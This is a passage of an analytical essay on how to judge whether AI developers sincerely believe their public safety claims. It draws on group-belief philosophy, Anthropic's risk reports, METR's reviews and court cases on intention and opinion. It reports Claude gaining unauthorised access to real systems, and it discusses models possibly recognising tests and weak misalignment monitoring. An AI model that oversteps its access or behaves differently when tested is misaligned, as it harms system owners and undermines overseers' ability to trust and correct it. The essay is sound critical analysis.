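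Jennifer Lackey objects that accounts like these make it too hard for a group to lie. In one of her examples, the directors of a tobacco company all believe that smoking is dangerous, but because so much money is at stake, they jointly adopt the official position that it is safe and advertise accordingly. The company is plainly lying. But if a joint commitment is enough for group belief, the company believes its advertisements and is only mistaken. Gilbert could answer that the directors committed themselves to *saying* that smoking is safe, not to believing it. The distinction is fair, but applying it requires finding out what the directors thought, which the account was supposed to make unnecessary. Lackey makes a related objection to accounts that build a group's belief by combining its members' judgements, since the members can endorse premises strategically.

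On Lackey's own account, a group believes something if a significant share of the members with authority over the matter (its "operative members") believe it, and their reasons don't clash badly when combined. By this standard, the three directors' company doesn't believe that its agent is safe, whatever the result of the vote. Lackey's account seems the most useful for judging risk claims, because it focuses on the people who could have changed the statement. List and Pettit's account is still needed to explain how an organisation can act consistently on a judgement that nobody in it has fully thought through.

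The people who write a statement may not be the ones with that authority. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, then resigned in 2026. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes Robinson's view that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough". His case shows that careful wording from a worried author is poor evidence of what the executives think. It doesn't show that anything in those reports was false, or that Robinson disbelieved it.

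### Policy, advocacy and indifference to truth

A company can act on an assumption without believing it, much as a court presumes that a defendant is innocent. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models, although it hadn't determined that the model was dangerous enough to need them. A reader who took "we treat this model as dangerous" as a finding would have misunderstood a policy. Mistaking a presumption of safety for a finding is more harmful. If a company's policy is to treat a model as safe until somebody proves otherwise, a customer who reads "we consider the model safe" may learn only that the burden of proof is on whoever thinks it's dangerous.

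Advocacy is speech meant to persuade, whether or not the speaker believes it. Lawyers, for example, argue for clients they think are guilty as well as those they think are innocent. When an AI company tells legislators that a bill would make the public less safe, its financial interest means it would probably have said something similar even if it didn't believe it, though this doesn't show that it is insincere. Advocates can also mislead by choosing which true statements to make.

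In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, this speaker says whatever suits his purpose, and it may happen to be true. Lackey applies the idea to groups, using the example of an oil company that says the chemicals it is spraying on a spill are safe without having checked.

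The company's records may show whether it is lying or indifferent to the truth. If it is lying, somebody there probably has evidence against the public statement. If it is indifferent, it may never have investigated, so the absence of a contradictory memo doesn't show that it was sincere. A more informative test is whether the statement would have changed if the facts had been different. If every launch announcement includes "safety is our highest priority", whatever the tests found, that sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about any particular model.

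### Signs that a company believes its statements

Agreement between a developer's public and private documents is one of the better signs that the developer believes what it says, because a company has less reason to reassure its own staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a claim in Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from one of the private figures that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

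The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it doesn't look like a lie. But it left out the company's doubt, which mattered because a doubling was its own threshold for concern. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Private documents can also mislead, because employees who expect regulators, courts or outside evaluators to read them may write with those readers in mind.

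A company is more likely to believe what it says if it accepts losses to act on it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of such losses written by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei says that Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but withheld them from general release until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. It also blocks so many biology questions that rivals advertise their own models as more permissive. Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, whose own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden much state law.

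Amodei acknowledges that people could find an ulterior motive for each of the sacrifices. A delay, for example, can also protect a company's reputation or give it time to build capacity. Withholding a model for four months is good evidence that a company thought the model was dangerous, but much weaker evidence that it believes its later statement that its models pose little risk.

Precise claims deserve more credit than vague ones because they can be shown to be wrong. METR could dispute Anthropic's position on the threshold only because "a factor of 2" is a number. "Safer than its predecessor" is less definite. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Evals are tests of a model's behaviour, and a model can do better on them without being less likely to cause harm. A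 company also chooses what to be precise about and can later choose differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report.

Admissions that damage a company are usually more credible than reassurances. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a fourth case of Claude gaining unauthorised access to a real system. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as serious. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also admitted it hadn't noticed earlier an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

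These admissions are some evidence that the company cares about more than its image, but a company that cared only about its image might also have made them. Anthropic found the transcripts behind the fourth incident while assembling material to share with METR, which might have discovered the incident anyway. An admission does less harm to a company's image when the news is likely to come out regardless. A company can also admit to small faults to make its denials of larger ones more believable.

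Revising a claim when the facts change suggests that the claim depends on the facts. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of the company's models autonomously contributing to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic again rated risk from misalignment "very low" in February 2026, then raised it to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents. An indifferent company would usually have little reason to raise such a rating, but by then the public had known about three of the incidents for two weeks, and leaving the rating alone would have been embarrassing. A revision in response to evidence that only the company had seen would be a better sign of belief.

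A record of kept promises is also good evidence if the promises were hard to keep. A company that has published ten reports on time has shown that it publishes reports, but not that it would delay a profitable model. Whether it would may remain unknown until it faces that choice.

### When a company changes its commitments

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic said it would pause training or releasing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's explanation that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The new policy keeps a commitment to hold back when Anthropic is in the lead,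 and requires risk reports every three to six months. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argued that it still served the original purposes, such as pushing the company to develop safeguards and testing policies that others could adopt.

In thezvi's view, Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The old policy was supposed to force the company either to do something expensive or to admit that it hadn't. The new policy, which thezvi calls "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", requires Anthropic to make a strong argument that its models are safe, but lets Anthropic decide what counts as a strong argument.

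Dropping the original promise doesn't show that it never expressed a real intention, because on Bratman's theory people can have intentions and later abandon them for good reasons. It also matters whether the reason was new. Anyone could have predicted in 2023 that competitors might not pause, and the 2024 version of the policy already said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. This suggests that the company's intention was conditional for some time before 2026, and that people who quoted the promise without the condition thought it was firmer than it was. The condition counts against the idea that Anthropic never meant any of it, but it also makes the promise alone a poor guide to what the company would have done under pressure.

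Other developers have changed course similarly. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to allow that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons from its published principles in February 2025, and two of its executives defended the new principles by citing global competition. Competitors' behaviour is a real consideration, but a company can nearly always appeal to it. A promise that lapses whenever a rival does something worse should reassure the public less than one without that condition, even if both are sincere.

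A developer may also never begin to do what it announced. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024, after the company had disbanded the team, that the team had never received close to that amount. If the report is right, OpenAI's conduct resembles that of an agent that announces tests and makes no preparation to run them. This gives more reason to doubt that the company meant what it said than if it had followed the commitment for two years and then publicly withdrawn it, although poor planning could also explain the failure.

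### METR's review of a low-risk claim

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It argued that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that severe misalignment was "very unlikely" to pervade a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge, and that the company was "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from such misalignment if it existed. It supported the second judgement with its experience of earlier models, its training methods and its tests. It also listed ways it might be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it thought.

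Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

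The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe.

The following figures, which come from neither organisation, illustrate why the reason matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a model is misaligned, that it can cause one, and that safeguards fail. An optimist puts these probabilities at 5%, 10% and 40%, each assuming the previous conditions hold. A sceptic puts them at 20%, 10% and 70%. The overall probability is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.2% for the optimist and 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 1.4% for the sceptic. They might both call that low. But if the next model is 80% likely to be capable enough, the optimist's figure rises to 1.6% and the sceptic's to 11.2%. Someone who thinks that only limited capabilities keep the risk low can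 accept the claim about July's models and still expect it to stop being true soon.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because reassuring results are weak evidence if the methods might have missed a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

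METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of the February report, which claimed that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR agreed, partly because of its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". One such error looks more like carelessness than deceit, though it would be worth checking whether a company's errors usually favour it.

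The review doesn't directly address whether Anthropic believed its risk rating. A company preparing to sell shares would want to call its risk low whether or not it believed it, so the rating alone is weak evidence of belief. The increase from "very low" is better evidence, as is the company's decision to show the withheld examples to a critic. The gap between the private and public evidence on monitoring is some evidence against belief, but it bears more on whether Anthropic was candid about its safeguards. The claim was probably true and Anthropic probably believed it, but the company's argument didn't justify much confidence in the claim. People confuse belief with justification when they defend the company by citing its sincerity or accuse it of lying because its evidence was poor.

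### What outside assessors can settle

An assessor inside a company can check whether the company ran the tests it describes, whether its private estimates match its public ones, and whether it overruled employees who disagreed. METR did some of this for a second project. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR studied internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks, and concluded that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider could not have established this from the public version.

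Readers then have to trust the assessor. METR's evaluators say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but a company with something to hide could also give them, so the redactions are weak evidence either way. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access to their models, and an assessor in that position may hesitate to offend them.

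Anthropic has since given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. This removes one obstacle, but executives may never write down what they think, and may write less if they know that assessors are reading. Assessors also can't learn what a model intends from the company's files if the company doesn't know. Full access might have shown whether Anthropic's staff believed its statement to Congress that the incidents weren't evidence of misaligned goals, but not whether the statement was true.

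### How courts judge intentions and opinions

In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company invited the public to lend it money, saying they would use the loans to improve its buildings and expand the business. They really wanted to pay pressing debts. When a lender sued, the directors argued that a statement about future plans couldn't be a false statement of fact. Lord Justice Bowen replied that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". He accepted that it may be very hard to prove what someone intended, but said that anyone who misstates their intention misstates a fact. The lender won, even though he had also relied partly on his own mistake about the loan's security.

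American courts apply the same idea to promises. Under the doctrine of promissory fraud, someone who makes a promise while intending not to keep it has misrepresented their intention, and may be liable for fraud as well as breach of contract. Failing to keep the promise isn't enough to prove that intention. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), the Supreme Court of California required further evidence, such as circumstances suggesting that the promisor never meant to perform. Similarly, if an agent says it will run tests and then skips them, an evaluator needs further evidence of this kind before calling the agent insincere.

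Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could have produced a ruling on what its founders intended. Musk accused the company's leaders of manipulating him into giving it $38 million, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The trial evidence included emails, diary entries and text messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A diary can be excellent evidence of intention, because its author usually isn't trying to persuade anyone. But it may record a passing mood, and one founder's private thoughts don't establish what the organisation intended, especially if the founders disagreed.

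The case didn't settle whether OpenAI's founders were sincere, because the jury found on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, and the jury didn't rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The unanimous verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). If Musk had sued in time, the court would have had to decide whether OpenAI's co-founders had misappropriated his donations and broken promises to him (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, 2026). The verdict therefore doesn't prove that the founders were sincere, and it is also a mistake to cite the diaries as if a court had found fraud.

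A claim that risk is low is more like an opinion than a promise, and the leading American case on opinions is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued it over some of them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But "we believe our contracts are lawful" is false if the company doesn't believe they are. Even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, investors would expect the company to have consulted a lawyer before saying this, and not to be ignoring its lawyers' advice. They wouldn't expect every fact to support the opinion, so the company needn't mention that one junior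 lawyer had doubts.

This rule treats belief and justification separately, and it addresses indifference by requiring a company to give an honest impression of how much it has investigated. It applies to registration statements, the documents that companies file before selling shares to the public, and Anthropic has now filed one. If an AI company wrote there that it believed its models posed little risk, an outside critic's disagreement wouldn't make the statement false. But the statement could mislead investors if the company hadn't seriously studied the risk, or if it left out that its own safety staff had generally concluded the opposite. The rule doesn't protect readers of an ordinary blog post, but they can still ask what a company would need to have done for its opinion to be worth relying on.

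Courts give much less weight to puffery, meaning vague or exaggerated praise that no reasonable buyer would rely on. In 2000 an American appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. "We are deeply committed to safety" would often count as puffery too. This distinction can reward vagueness, because a company that promises to run a particular test takes on more legal risk than one that only praises its own values.

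In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, decided in England in 1892, the seller of a supposed influenza remedy had offered £100 to anyone who caught the disease after using it as directed. When Louisa Carlill did so and claimed the money, the company said the offer was mere puffery. The court disagreed, partly because the advertisement said the company had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. The deposit was good evidence that the company meant to pay, but not that it believed the remedy worked, since it might only have expected few people to claim.
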